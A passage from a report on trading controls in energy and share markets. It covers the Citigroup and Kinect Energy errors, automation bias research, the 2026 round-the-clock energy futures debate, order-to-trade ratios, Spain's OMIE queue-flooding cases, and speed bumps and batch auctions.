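Automatic controls contained much more of the error. They suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion that had begun to trade. The slow schedule also helped, because the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it had received over 14 minutes of trading. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares outside the UK, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

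The FCA found that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none. Another control suspended orders for a share after its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not reviewed it since. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

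An energy firm that limits each order but not the total has the same gap, and one mistake can affect every quarter-hour of a day.

### Kinect Energy: time to act but no power to correct

The third failure happened in a day-ahead auction, where people have hours to check their bids. On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a small Norwegian company, mistakenly sold an average of 5,787 MW in Finland for every hour of the next day, according to Nord Pool's *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023). Finland's government gave its account in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). Kinect had offered the power at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price the auction allowed, which meant it was offering to pay buyers to take it. The offer equalled about half of Finland's expected generation and was around a hundred times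 the normal size.

Nobody caught the bidding error before the deadline, so the auction program calculated prices as if the power existed. The Finnish price fell to −€500 for ten hours. It averaged −€203.40 over the whole day (Argus Media, *Finland probes investigation into bidding error*, 2023). The Nordic average was €35.28 (Bloomberg, *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices*, 2023).

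The error was obvious once the prices came out, and delivery had not yet begun, but the exchanges refused to correct the result. A Nord Pool spokesperson said it was up to the participant to resolve the issue, according to *Bidding error sees Finnish day-ahead power price tumble*.

The error could still have caused a physical shortage. Power plants would have had to pay to produce at the negative prices, so their owners had a reason to shut them down, even though it was below freezing throughout the country. The Finnish grid operator, Fingrid, campaigned for owners to keep their plants available, and they did. Kinect then bought the missing energy in the intraday market, where sellers asked for about €70–80 per MWh, although they could have asked for up to €10,000. Finland's government also considered it lucky that Kinect had honoured its commitments.

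Kinect had sold about 139,000 MWh (5,787 MW × 24 hours). At the average auction price, it would have had to pay the buyers roughly €28 million, and replacing all of the energy at €75 per MWh would have cost roughly another €10 million.

The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) cleared Nord Pool of breaching the EU rules for day-ahead and intraday trading. A separate Finnish investigation under REMIT was still open then. Finland had asked the European Commission to allow and require exchanges to correct obvious errors. This would have helped in Kinect's case, but cancelling a published result disrupts firms that have already planned their production around it. A cap on each firm's total bid, which the exchange could check before the deadline, would avoid that disruption.

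### Why supervisors miss faults

Staff at Knight and Citigroup had information about the faults available to them well before they stopped the trading. Psychologists have long studied why people who supervise machines miss such information. Their evidence comes mainly from industrial control rooms and aircraft rather than energy trading.

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that when almost nothing happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they rarely use, and they need those skills most when the machine fails, because the situation is then likely to be unusual.

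Bainbridge also argued that if a firm uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, a person cannot check each of its decisions in real time. Automatic alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge suggested regular practice, on a simulator if necessary, and pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. A trading firm could follow this advice by rehearsing the use of its kill function, including who may press it before anyone knows what caused the problem.

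Later experiments measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to report six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students often followed it even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

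Better training might not solve the problem. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Citigroup's covering desk was in a similar position because it was answering clients' questions about the falling market. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

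The Citigroup trader made almost the opposite mistake by ignoring correct warnings. Researchers call it alarm fatigue when people learn to dismiss alarms that are frequent or unhelpful. The FCA did not establish that this happened at Citigroup, but it faulted the bank for letting traders override warnings they had not read. Reducing the number of alerts does not fully solve the problem, because the second monitoring team missed most of the error after its software had filtered the alerts.

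### Whether a duty to supervise adds control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies, such as those that assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what most of these policies require. Such policies then create a false sense of security and help justify the use of faulty algorithms. They also let agencies and vendors blame an algorithm's mistakes on the person who was supposed to catch them.

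Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. A trading firm could run a comparable test through an unannounced drill, in which someone triggers a fault in a test system and measures how long the staff on duty take to stop it.

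Green's point about people's abilities fits the trading cases better than the point about blame. Knight and Citigroup both had staff watching positions or orders, but the staff did not stop the errors in time to prevent large losses. The regulators did not treat human error as an excuse. The SEC penalised Knight for its missing controls, and the FCA counted the design of Citigroup's warning window among the firm's failings. A firm may still blame the trader internally, and a regulator that only checks whether someone was on duty would give the firm little reason to improve its controls.

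Defenders of human oversight can reply that watching a screen is only part of the job. People also decide how much an algorithm may trade, and no automatic limit can be better than the number someone chose for it. They can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, as Fingrid and the Finnish power producers did in 2023. They also remain accountable. Unlike a program, a manager who may lose a job or pay a fine has a reason to set the limits carefully.

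This reply is convincing for decisions that allow hours or days. It is weaker for faults that cause damage in seconds, where the supervisor mostly depends on limits set earlier. People can also neglect those limits, as Citigroup did when it left its price threshold at 15% for two years. Requiring firms to review limits regularly would therefore probably prevent more losses than requiring them to watch the screen more closely, although they still need someone on duty for the faults that no limit catches.

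### The dispute over round-the-clock energy futures

Longer trading hours make it harder to keep someone on duty. In 2026, the US futures industry argued over whether energy futures should trade at weekends. CME Group, which runs the main US market for crude oil futures, already offers them for 23 hours a day from Sunday evening to Friday afternoon, or about 115 hours a week. In June, CME Group (2026) announced a 10-barrel oil contract that would trade around the clock from 30 August. The standard contract covers 1,000 barrels.

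Staffing a single post for all 168 hours of the week would take more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. To keep both a trader and an independent risk officer on duty, as RTS 6 requires in the EU, a firm would need more than eight.

Weekend news is the main argument for longer trading hours. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on a weekend, when traditional oil futures markets were closed. Much of the trading took place on platforms such as Hyperliquid, which never close, according to The Block's *CFTC approves individual stock perpetual futures trading in US* (2026). Firms that used only the traditional exchanges could not adjust their positions until those exchanges reopened. CME presented its contract as a transparent, regulated alternative to platforms like Hyperliquid.

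In May, CFTC staff issued a non-binding advisory on round-the-clock trading that covered the need for adequate compliance staff overnight and at weekends, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In June, the agency asked for public comments on energy futures in particular. National Law Review's *24/7 Trading and Clearing* (2026) reports that CME tried to certify its own contract on 8 July, while this consultation was still open, and that the CFTC suspended the listing the next day. CFTC chairman Michael Selig called CME's decision "wholly inappropriate", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Blocks CME's 24/7 Trading for Crude Oil Futures*.

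In August, FIA (2026) told the CFTC that a broad move to round-the-clock energy futures would be premature. Its members include the clearing firms that guarantee customers' trades and collect margin, the collateral that covers possible losses. Suppose a customer buys oil futures on Friday and the price falls on Saturday. The clearing firm needs more margin, but the customer's finance staff and bank may be unavailable until Monday. Weekend news could make the position riskier even if the exchange were closed, but FIA argues that weekend trading adds a new problem because prices and positions can change while nobody can collect margin.

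A program could close the customer's position automatically, but FIA warns that in a thin weekend market this could push the price down further and trigger more forced sales. It could also deprive a refinery of a position that protects it against price changes. CME's contract did not rely on automatic liquidation, but closing a position by hand requires staff and willing buyers. FIA's members estimated that a weekend seller might have to accept a price as much as 100 ticks (minimum price steps) away from the market.

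Clearing firms would bear some of these risks themselves, so FIA has an interest in the outcome. FIA acknowledged that nobody has the data to assess weekend energy trading on a regulated US exchange, and argued that this was reason for caution. Keely (2026) reports in *Fintechs Back 24/7 Futures Trading As Energy Producers Balk* that energy producers also warned the CFTC against the change, while many trading platforms thought they could manage the risks.

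CME's experience suggests that staffing continuous trading is difficult but possible. It already offers continuous trading in crypto futures, and *Weekend staffing looms as 24/7 trading hurdle* quotes its risk manager, Kate Hughes, as saying that getting people comfortable with weekend work was "not an easy task by any means". European intraday electricity markets also trade at night and at weekends, because people use power at all hours. Physical crude oil in the US trades mostly during weekday working hours, so at weekends there would be no active physical market to keep futures prices close to the price of physical oil.

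On 2 October, CME Group withdrew its filing. It said important participants feared unintended consequences if energy trading went round the clock without further study, but complained that other venues already offered such contracts. The CFTC has scheduled a roundtable on continuous derivatives trading for 15 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC to Host Roundtable on 24/7 Trading in Derivatives Markets*, 2026). Staffing is on the agenda, along with margin and weekend trading (Newsroom America, *CFTC Names Participants for Roundtable on 24/7 Derivatives Trading*, 2026).

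## Limits and charges on the number of orders

An exchange processes every firm's orders on the same computers, so a program that sends too many messages can slow trading for everyone, even if it stays within its owner's risk limits. According to ACM, exchanges set conditions for algorithms mainly to keep their trading systems stable and prices reliable. Exchanges have three tools for limiting messages.

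A message throttle caps how many messages a participant may send in a given period, and the exchange automatically rejects or delays the rest. A cap on the order-to-trade ratio limits a firm's messages in proportion to its completed trades. Exchanges typically calculate the ratio after the trading session, so a breach leads to a warning or penalty but does not block the orders. A message fee charges firms for each message, or for each one above a threshold, and firms decide which messages are worth paying for.

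Of the three, only the throttle can give a supervisor more time during a fault. The faulty battery program in the earlier example had sold 350 MW when the trader stopped it after 35 seconds. If the exchange had accepted only one 1 MW order from the program every eight seconds, the program would have sold 5 MW by then.

The throttle would also slow down a program that works correctly. If it applied to cancellations, the battery might not be able to withdraw its €80 offer before a wind farm's program bought the power. Exchanges can avoid this by exempting cancellations. A throttle also does little to limit the energy sold if one message can contain a hundred orders, as some exchanges allow.

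### Calculating the ratio

ACER counts every submission, amendment and cancellation of an order as a separate event:

order-to-trade ratio = (submissions + amendments + cancellations) ÷ trades

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. In one hour, a market maker might submit 42 orders, amend them 600 times as forecasts change, trade 40 of them and cancel the other two. A second firm might submit 5,000 orders, trade two and cancel the rest. A third might submit only two orders but amend them 5,000 times before both trade.

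| Firm | Submissions | Amendments | Cancellations | Trades | Ratio, submissions only | Ratio, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 42 | 600 | 2 | 40 | 1.05 | 16.1 |
| Flooding with new orders | 5,000 | 0 | 4,998 | 2 | 2,500 | 4,999 |
| Flooding with amendments | 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2,501 |

If the exchange counts only submissions, the third firm has a lower ratio than the market maker. Counting all events reveals the large number of amendments, but it also makes the market maker's ratio fifteen times higher. A limit of 10 would be generous if only submissions counted, but it would penalise the market maker if all events did.

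Firms can also lower their ratio by trading more. If the second firm made another 100 tiny trades, each with a single order, its ratio would fall from 4,999 to 99. Calculating the ratio by volume as well makes this harder, because tiny trades add little to the volume traded.

MiFID II requires trading venues that allow algorithmic trading to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. The technical standard RTS 9, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566, requires them to calculate this ratio by both number and volume. The ratio is orders divided by trades, minus one, so the market maker's ratio by number would be 15.1. Amendments and cancellations count as orders, but cancellations made with a kill function do not, so using one to stop a faulty algorithm does not raise a firm's ratio.

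RTS 9 lets each venue set its own maximum ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. MiFID II also allows venues to charge higher fees for cancelled orders and for firms with a high ratio. Sociedad de Bolsas' *Calculation of the Ratio of Unexecuted Orders and Trades* (2022) lists the ratio among the measures that control the flow of orders on Spain's share-trading system. According to ACER, the derivatives exchange Eurex has applied its current ratio since January 2021. The MiFID II duty to limit the ratio covers exchanges for gas and power futures, while exchanges for physical power set their own limits.

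### Why the ratio is rising

ACER has calculated the yearly ratio of order events to trades for 2016 to 2025. In continuous intraday electricity trading, the ratio rose roughly linearly and stayed below 18. In next-month gas at the TTF, it rose much more steeply, roughly exponentially. ACER's figures do not show how much of the increase algorithms caused.

A high ratio of orders to trades is not by itself evidence of harm. A market maker has to update its prices whenever a forecast changes, and other firms benefit from trading at current prices. Sellers of solar power also revise many orders with each new forecast, so they send many messages but make hardly any trades when few buyers are active.

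A low ratio also does not show that an algorithm is working properly. Buyers accepted every order from the faulty battery program, so its ratio was exactly one. Knight Capital's router also caused damage through millions of completed trades. The ratio is therefore more useful for detecting programs that burden the exchange than programs whose positions are out of control.

ACER monitors the ratio partly to detect quote stuffing, in which a firm enters, changes or cancels large numbers of orders to slow competitors down, confuse them or hide its own strategy. The best-documented case in energy is Spain's intraday market.

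### How invalid orders won a place in the queue

OMIE runs the short-term power exchange for Spain and Portugal. In 2022 it opened continuous trading in electricity for the next day at 15:10 each day. At 21:50 it suspended this trading for an auction and put outstanding orders on hold. When trading resumed at about 22:00, new capacity to export power to France often became available, and buyers across the border were paying much more than Spanish prices.

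These buyers traded with the sell orders at the front of the queue. OMIE restored the held orders in the sequence it had first received them, so a firm had to submit its orders before its competitors at 15:10 to be at the front of the queue at 22:00.

OMIE checked incoming orders for all products one at a time, in a single queue, and rejected any next-day order that it processed before 15:10. A firm could only guess when a single order would reach the front, but if it sent hundreds, it could expect one to get there just after 15:10, while the rest delayed its competitors' orders.

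CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A. por presunta manipulación* (2024), a decision by Spain's energy and competition regulator, describes a case from 8 October 2022. In 43 seconds, the electricity supplier Gesternova sent 156 orders for one hour of the next day. OMIE rejected 140 because they came too early and 15 because they exceeded the firm's maximum power. It accepted the remaining order, sent at 15:10:02, which became the first in the book. Six other firms together sent only 21 orders for that hour.

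Between 30 September and 30 December, OMIE accepted 2.2% of Gesternova's 74,797 next-day orders. About a fifth of the accepted orders were first in their order book. Other firms complained about delays. Orders appeared on screen only after OMIE had checked them, so the large number of orders also delayed the price information that traders relied on.

### A throttle that made the flooding worse

OMIE published an instruction on excessive messages on 4 April 2022. It introduced two order-to-trade ratios, one for each contract and one for each firm's trading over a day, and allowed OMIE to disable a firm's trading program. From 10 October, OMIE also required at least eight seconds between a firm's order messages. If a message came too soon, or contained a next-day order before 15:10, OMIE rejected the whole message.

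Gesternova continued to flood the system, sending 100,288 messages between 10 October and 30 December. OMIE rejected 96.6% of them, nearly all for breaking the eight-second rule. On 13 December, Gesternova sent more than 20,000 in three minutes. OMIE reported that firms were now sending invalid messages purely to occupy the queue.

The throttle failed because a rejected message still took up processing time. An exchange can prevent this by discarding excess messages before they join the common queue. The ratios probably could not have caught the flood either, because OMIE did not count the orders in messages it rejected.

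OMIE's staff noticed the flooding and repeatedly wrote to Gesternova. On 18 October they threatened to disable its program. On 13 December Gesternova replied that it needed to send this many messages to compete and would have to send even more the next day. OMIE disabled the program from 16 December, 59 days after the threat, and Gesternova had a new one approved on 5 January 2023. The staff had plenty of time to act, but their warnings had little effect while flooding remained profitable.

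The energy company Axpo Iberia also sent large numbers of orders. CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L. por presunta manipulación* (2024) found that OMIE had rejected 96.5% of Axpo's messages after the throttle began. Axpo argued that it had broken the time limit on only two days, in response to its competitors' flooding. It also said that OMIE's server timestamped messages when it processed them, not when they arrived, so messages sent far enough apart could appear too close together. CNMC rejected the defence, but a throttle that measured time this way would have a real design flaw, because it could block messages from firms due to a queue that others created.

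### One firm with 35 identities

The consultancy Neuro Energía y Gestión got around the throttle by using other firms' identities. According to CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a 35 agentes por presunta manipulación* (2024), Neuro held the digital trading certificates of 34 firms, mostly small electricity suppliers that used its services. Five of these firms had not authorised it to use their certificates in the continuous intraday market.

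OMIE's limits applied to each certificate separately. With 35 certificates, Neuro could send a message every 0.23 seconds on average without breaking the eight-second rule, and each message could contain up to 100 orders.

Neuro also filled the queue just before 15:10 with orders to buy power for the same day, which OMIE could accept because trading in those hours was already open. Each was for the minimum quantity, 0.1 MWh, at a price between −€100 and −€400 per MWh, which meant sellers would have had to pay Neuro to take their power. Neuro then added its genuine orders to sell power for the next day. Over 125 trading days it sent 160,857 of these buy orders, none of which traded. They made up 39% of all orders from all firms in the critical minutes.

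OMIE sent warnings to 26 of the 35 firms. The clients forwarded the warnings to Neuro, which assured them that the errors were isolated. OMIE's instruction allowed up to five breaches a month, and each client saw only its own warnings, so none could tell how large the operation was. CNMC cleared all 34 clients, though it criticised handing trading credentials to someone else. Exchanges can close this gap by applying limits to whoever controls the orders, but they must know who that is.

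### Which step removed the incentive

On 4 March 2023, under new market rules, OMIE began restoring the orders with the best prices first after the evening auction, regardless of when they had arrived. The change was part of a wider revision of the rules that OMIE had opened to public consultation in May 2022, according to Spain's official gazette, BOE (2023).

Arriving first at 15:10 no longer guaranteed a place at the front, which removed the main reason to flood the queue with orders. But the race moved to the last moments before 21:50, when OMIE fixed the ranking by price. A firm that filled the queue then could probably still stop competitors from improving their prices in time. CNMC found that Neuro continued its manipulation until 15 March.

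CNMC opened its case against Neuro and its clients on 16 March, twelve days after the rule change, so the evidence cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The rule change is still the most convincing explanation for the end of the 15:10 race, because neither the ratios nor the throttle had stopped it.

In 2024 CNMC fined Gesternova €6 million and Neuro €1.08 million, and ACER reports a fine of €1.5 million for Axpo. CNMC estimated that Gesternova gained €6.83 million and Neuro €6.98 million, more than it fined either company. It calculated these gains by comparing their sale prices at the reopening with average day-ahead prices. The companies might have made some of this profit without flooding, so the figures may overstate what they gained from the manipulation.

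Spanish law limits fines for a serious breach to €6 million, or to 10% of the firm's turnover if that is less. Both fines were at the limit, and Neuro received a 20% discount for paying early. A firm that expected to keep profits larger than the fine would have had little financial reason to stop, especially since the fines came more than a year after the trading.

Gesternova argued that it had competed under the rules of the time, and that the later change showed the rules had been at fault. CNMC replied that firms may compete on price or speed, but not by preventing the exchange from processing other firms' orders. In the Neuro case, it added that whether sending orders in bulk is an offence depends on the effect on the market and on the timing and content of the orders.

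### Message fees in share markets

OMIE's controls targeted abuse, whereas a general fee also affects firms that send many messages for legitimate reasons. The best evidence on the effects of such fees comes from share markets in Canada, Italy and Norway, which all introduced charges in 2012. Researchers looked mainly at the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and at depth, the quantity that traders can buy or sell near those prices.

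In April 2012, Canada's investment industry regulator began funding its market surveillance by charging brokers according to how many messages they sent, including cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan compared trading before and after the change in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013). Messages fell by 30%, but the bid-ask spread rose by 9%.

The Italian stock exchange introduced its charge in the same month, but only for firms that sent more than 100 orders per trade in a day. In *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (2015), Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that depth collapsed. Spreads did not widen systematically, but each trade moved the price further. Depth also fell on competing platforms that had not introduced the charge.

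Oslo's stock exchange followed in September 2012 with a fee of 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each order above 70 per trade, calculated monthly. The exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or amendments that improved an order's price or quantity. *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (2018), by Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard, found that order-to-trade ratios fell, while spreads, depth and volatility stayed largely the same.

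### Why spreads and depth responded differently

The Canadian fee applied from the first message, so every price update cost market makers more. A market maker that updates less often runs a greater risk that someone will trade at its outdated price. It can protect itself by buying at a lower price and selling at a higher one, which widens the spread.

Italian firms could avoid the charge by staying below 100 orders per trade. They could do this by keeping their best offers and cutting orders further from the best price, which reduces depth but leaves the spread unchanged. Friederich and Payne attribute the fall on other platforms to electronic traders who supplied orders to several venues and withdrew orders elsewhere when the charge made them less active in Milan.

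Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo avoided these effects because its exemptions protected orders that other traders could use. Other traders have time to accept an offer that stays in the book for several seconds, but one that disappears within milliseconds mostly adds to the exchange's workload. Three markets are too few to prove this, because they also differed in size, competition between venues and the firms that traded there.

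For intraday electricity, a loss of depth could matter more than a wider spread. The battery in the first example paid €1,129 for 22 MW at €37 and 7 MW at €45. If only 17 MW had been available at €37, it would have needed 12 MW at €45 and paid €1,169, even with the same best price. A 9% increase in a €1 spread would add only about €1.30 to the cost of buying 29 MWh, if the buyer pays half the spread.

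Europe's power exchanges also pool many of their intraday orders in a shared book, so a fee on one exchange could reduce what traders on others can buy, as in Italy. An energy exchange that wanted to copy Oslo would have to choose its own time limit, because a second is a long time in share trading but may be short for a quarter-hour power contract that trades only occasionally.

### What the studies can say about stability

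The three studies mostly measure ordinary trading. They provide good evidence that a badly designed fee can make trading more expensive, but much weaker evidence on whether fees prevent crashes or system failures, which are rare and may not occur in a few months of data. Volatility in Oslo did not change, which suggests that the fee there did not make normal trading less stable, but it is little help in predicting how the market would behave if a large algorithm failed.

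Fewer messages should make an exchange's systems less likely to overload, and the Spanish case shows that this danger is real for energy. But if a power plant fails an hour before delivery, its owner may have to buy hundreds of megawatts at once, and the price would jump more if the limits had thinned the order book. The share-market studies cannot show which effect would be larger in electricity, where the buyer cannot wait for a calmer day.

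## Deliberate delays and periodic auctions

After limits on messages failed to stop the race to be first at 15:10, OMIE ended it by reducing the advantage of arriving early. Speed bumps and batch auctions apply a similar idea to everyday trading. A speed bump is a deliberate delay, usually of microseconds or milliseconds (millionths or thousandths of a second), that an exchange adds to some or all orders. A batch auction collects orders over an interval and clears them together at one price. Most of the evidence on both comes from share markets, but European electricity markets already combine continuous trading with auctions.

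### Racing to an outdated price

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 20 MW for 18:00–19:00 at €81 per MWh. At 16:00 a large power plant fails, and its owner publishes the outage. Power for that hour is now worth €95 per MWh. The market maker's program tries to cancel the €81 offer while four other programs try to accept it. A firm that buys the 20 MWh at €81 and resells it at €95 earns €280 at the market maker's expense.

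All five programs read the same notice at the same moment. But the exchange processes one message at a time, so one program's message has to come first. If the programs are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time.

Suppose the fastest buyer's order reaches the exchange 2.0 milliseconds after the notice and the cancellation arrives at 2.5 milliseconds. The result depends on the market's design.

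| Market design | Buy order takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | After 2.0 ms | After 2.5 ms | Buyer gets 20 MW at €81 |
| 3 ms delay on every message | After 5.0 ms | After 5.5 ms | Buyer gets 20 MW at €81 |
| 3 ms delay on buy order only | After 5.0 ms | After 2.5 ms | Market maker withdraws the offer |
| Batch auction every second | At the next auction | Before the next auction | Market maker almost always withdraws the offer |

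Delaying every message equally doesn't change the outcome, because the messages still arrive in the same order. A delay that exempts cancellations gives the market maker a three-millisecond head start. That is enough here, but a market maker that needed six milliseconds would still lose.

In the batch auction, the buyer's lead of half a millisecond matters only if the auction falls within that half-millisecond. With one auction a second, the chance of that is 1 in 2,000. Even then, the four buyers compete on price. Each wants the 20 MW and would pay up to €95, so the auction clears at about €95 and the market maker loses almost nothing.

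### Why faster machines do not end the race

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim traced this problem to the design of exchanges. Economists already knew that market makers lose money to traders with private information. The paper showed that market makers also lose money on news that everyone sees at once, because a continuous market processes orders one at a time and someone's order is always first.

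The model has N equally fast firms. One is the market maker, and the others try to trade at its outdated prices, which is known as sniping. Let L be the value of an outdated offer to the sniper who gets it. The market maker loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, and each sniper wins it with probability 1/N. Let R be what the market maker earns from ordinary customers between one piece of news and the next. Firms can choose either role, so both must pay equally well:

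R − L × (N − 1)/N = L/N, and therefore R = L

In the example, L is €280 and N is 5. The market maker expects to lose €224 per race and each sniper expects to gain €56, so customers must pay the market maker €280 through the spread. With ten firms, the expected loss rises to €252 and each sniper's expected gain falls to €28, but customers still pay €280. (The full model also allows for the fact that a wider spread makes fewer offers worth sniping.)

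More competition therefore divides the same prize among more firms, and faster machines do not shrink it. Each firm still has a reason to buy faster machines, because a slower firm never wins. Budish and colleagues consider this spending socially wasteful.

Their data came from two investments that follow the same index of US shares, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged, and traders could profit from the difference. The median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. The paper estimated the total profit from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

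Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which traders submit sealed bids and everyone trades at the same price. If too many orders compete at that price, each gets a proportional share, regardless of when it arrived. In a letter to the CFTC, they added that the design of continuous markets implicitly assumes infinitely fast computers, whereas batching allows for the time real computers need. The flooding of OMIE's queue exploited this weakness of continuous markets.

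### Races in London shares

Ordinary exchange data do not show who lost a race, because an order that arrives too late is not recorded in the order book. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders and failed cancellations. The records covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

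Each share in the FTSE 100 index had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the first loser's but was processed first because of small random variations in the exchange's systems.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22% of the volume traded in these shares. Six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that a market design without them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

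These figures do not carry over directly to electricity. *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues, 2026) reports 240.4 million order messages in Germany's continuous intraday market in 2021, an average of 7.6 a second across all products. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Continuous Intraday Market Bidding* (Boukas, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) reports that spreads averaged several hundred times the smallest possible price step in 2015. An outdated offer is worth taking only if the news moves the price past it, and such wide spreads make this less likely. Races are therefore probably rarer in power than in London shares, but a plant failure can make a single race worth far more than £2.

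### Speed bumps and the traders they spare

The US share exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). An equal delay does not change which trader comes first, but it does not apply to IEX's own computer, which immediately reprices pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges. When a price changes elsewhere, a sniper's order reaches IEX too late to trade with a pegged order at the old price.

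This would be hard to copy in electricity. IEX can calculate a pegged order's new price from other exchanges' prices, but a power exchange has no formula for calculating that a plant failure has raised the value of the evening hour from €81 to €95.

Since 2015, the Canadian share exchange TSX Alpha has delayed almost all orders by a random one to three milliseconds, according to Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*. The delay applies to orders that would trade immediately, while fast market makers can still change their prices without the delay.

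Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares and three exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 1,000. The investor's orders reach the other two exchanges immediately, but Alpha delays the order it receives. A market maker on Alpha sees the trades elsewhere and can raise its price before the delayed order takes effect. The delay protects the market maker from snipers, but it also lets the market maker avoid an investor who simply wants to buy a large amount.

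*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay increased the profits of fast market makers on Alpha at the expense of other market makers and of the market as a whole. Alpha could attract small orders that rarely move prices, which left other exchanges with a larger share of the orders that cost market makers money. This objection applies to speed bumps in general, because a delay on one exchange also affects which orders go to the others.

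The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that the same redesign had changed trading costs across the market. It also did not find that Alpha had drawn many small investors' orders away from exchanges with conventional fees. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes the evidence as mixed. Alpha also changed its fees in the redesign, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

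Futures markets followed in 2019, when the exchange ICE Futures US planned a three-millisecond delay for its daily gold and silver contracts. The delay would apply to orders that would trade immediately, but not to waiting orders, even when traders amended or cancelled them, according to the CFTC (2019). CAIA, an association of investment professionals, reported that ICE wanted to attract firms that had stayed away because they were too slow.

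The CFTC allowed the delay, the first of its kind in futures trading, although it said there was little data on the likely effects (Investment Executive). The rule did not mention gold, silver or a length of three milliseconds, so CFTC staff stated that their view covered only a three-millisecond delay for gold and silver contracts, according to JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2019).

Commissioner Dan Berkovitz disagreed with the decision, calling delays that deliberately disadvantage certain traders "discriminatory" and "anti-competitive" (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, 2019). One reply is that continuous trading already favours the firms that spend most on speed. However, an exchange that decides whom to delay can favour the customers that bring it the most business.

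A buyer facing a delay on one European power exchange might be able to avoid it by reaching the same offer through another, because the exchanges share an order book. To be effective, a delay would therefore have to apply to the whole shared book. In Germany, the shared book closes an hour before delivery. After that, an exchange could impose its own delay, but firms could move their orders to a competitor.

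### Taiwan gives up batch auctions

Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), although some European share exchanges run periodic auctions alongside it. The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had held an auction every five seconds since 2014 and switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020 (Taipei Times, 2020).

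The switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted markets everywhere. To allow for this, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) matched 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones. It compared trading from November 2019 to January 2020 with trading from May to July 2020, leaving out the most turbulent months.

Market makers' losses from price moves just after they traded rose by 36.4%, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and profits, fell by 10.9%. Overall, the spread traders actually paid rose by 5.1%. In less frequently traded shares, the two effects cancelled each other out.

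Trading volume also increased, probably because of sniping. This may help explain why exchanges prefer continuous trading, since they earn more when volume rises.

Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same change, finding that depth more than doubled and that volatility fell by 18% relative to Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a market maker and has an interest in the outcome.

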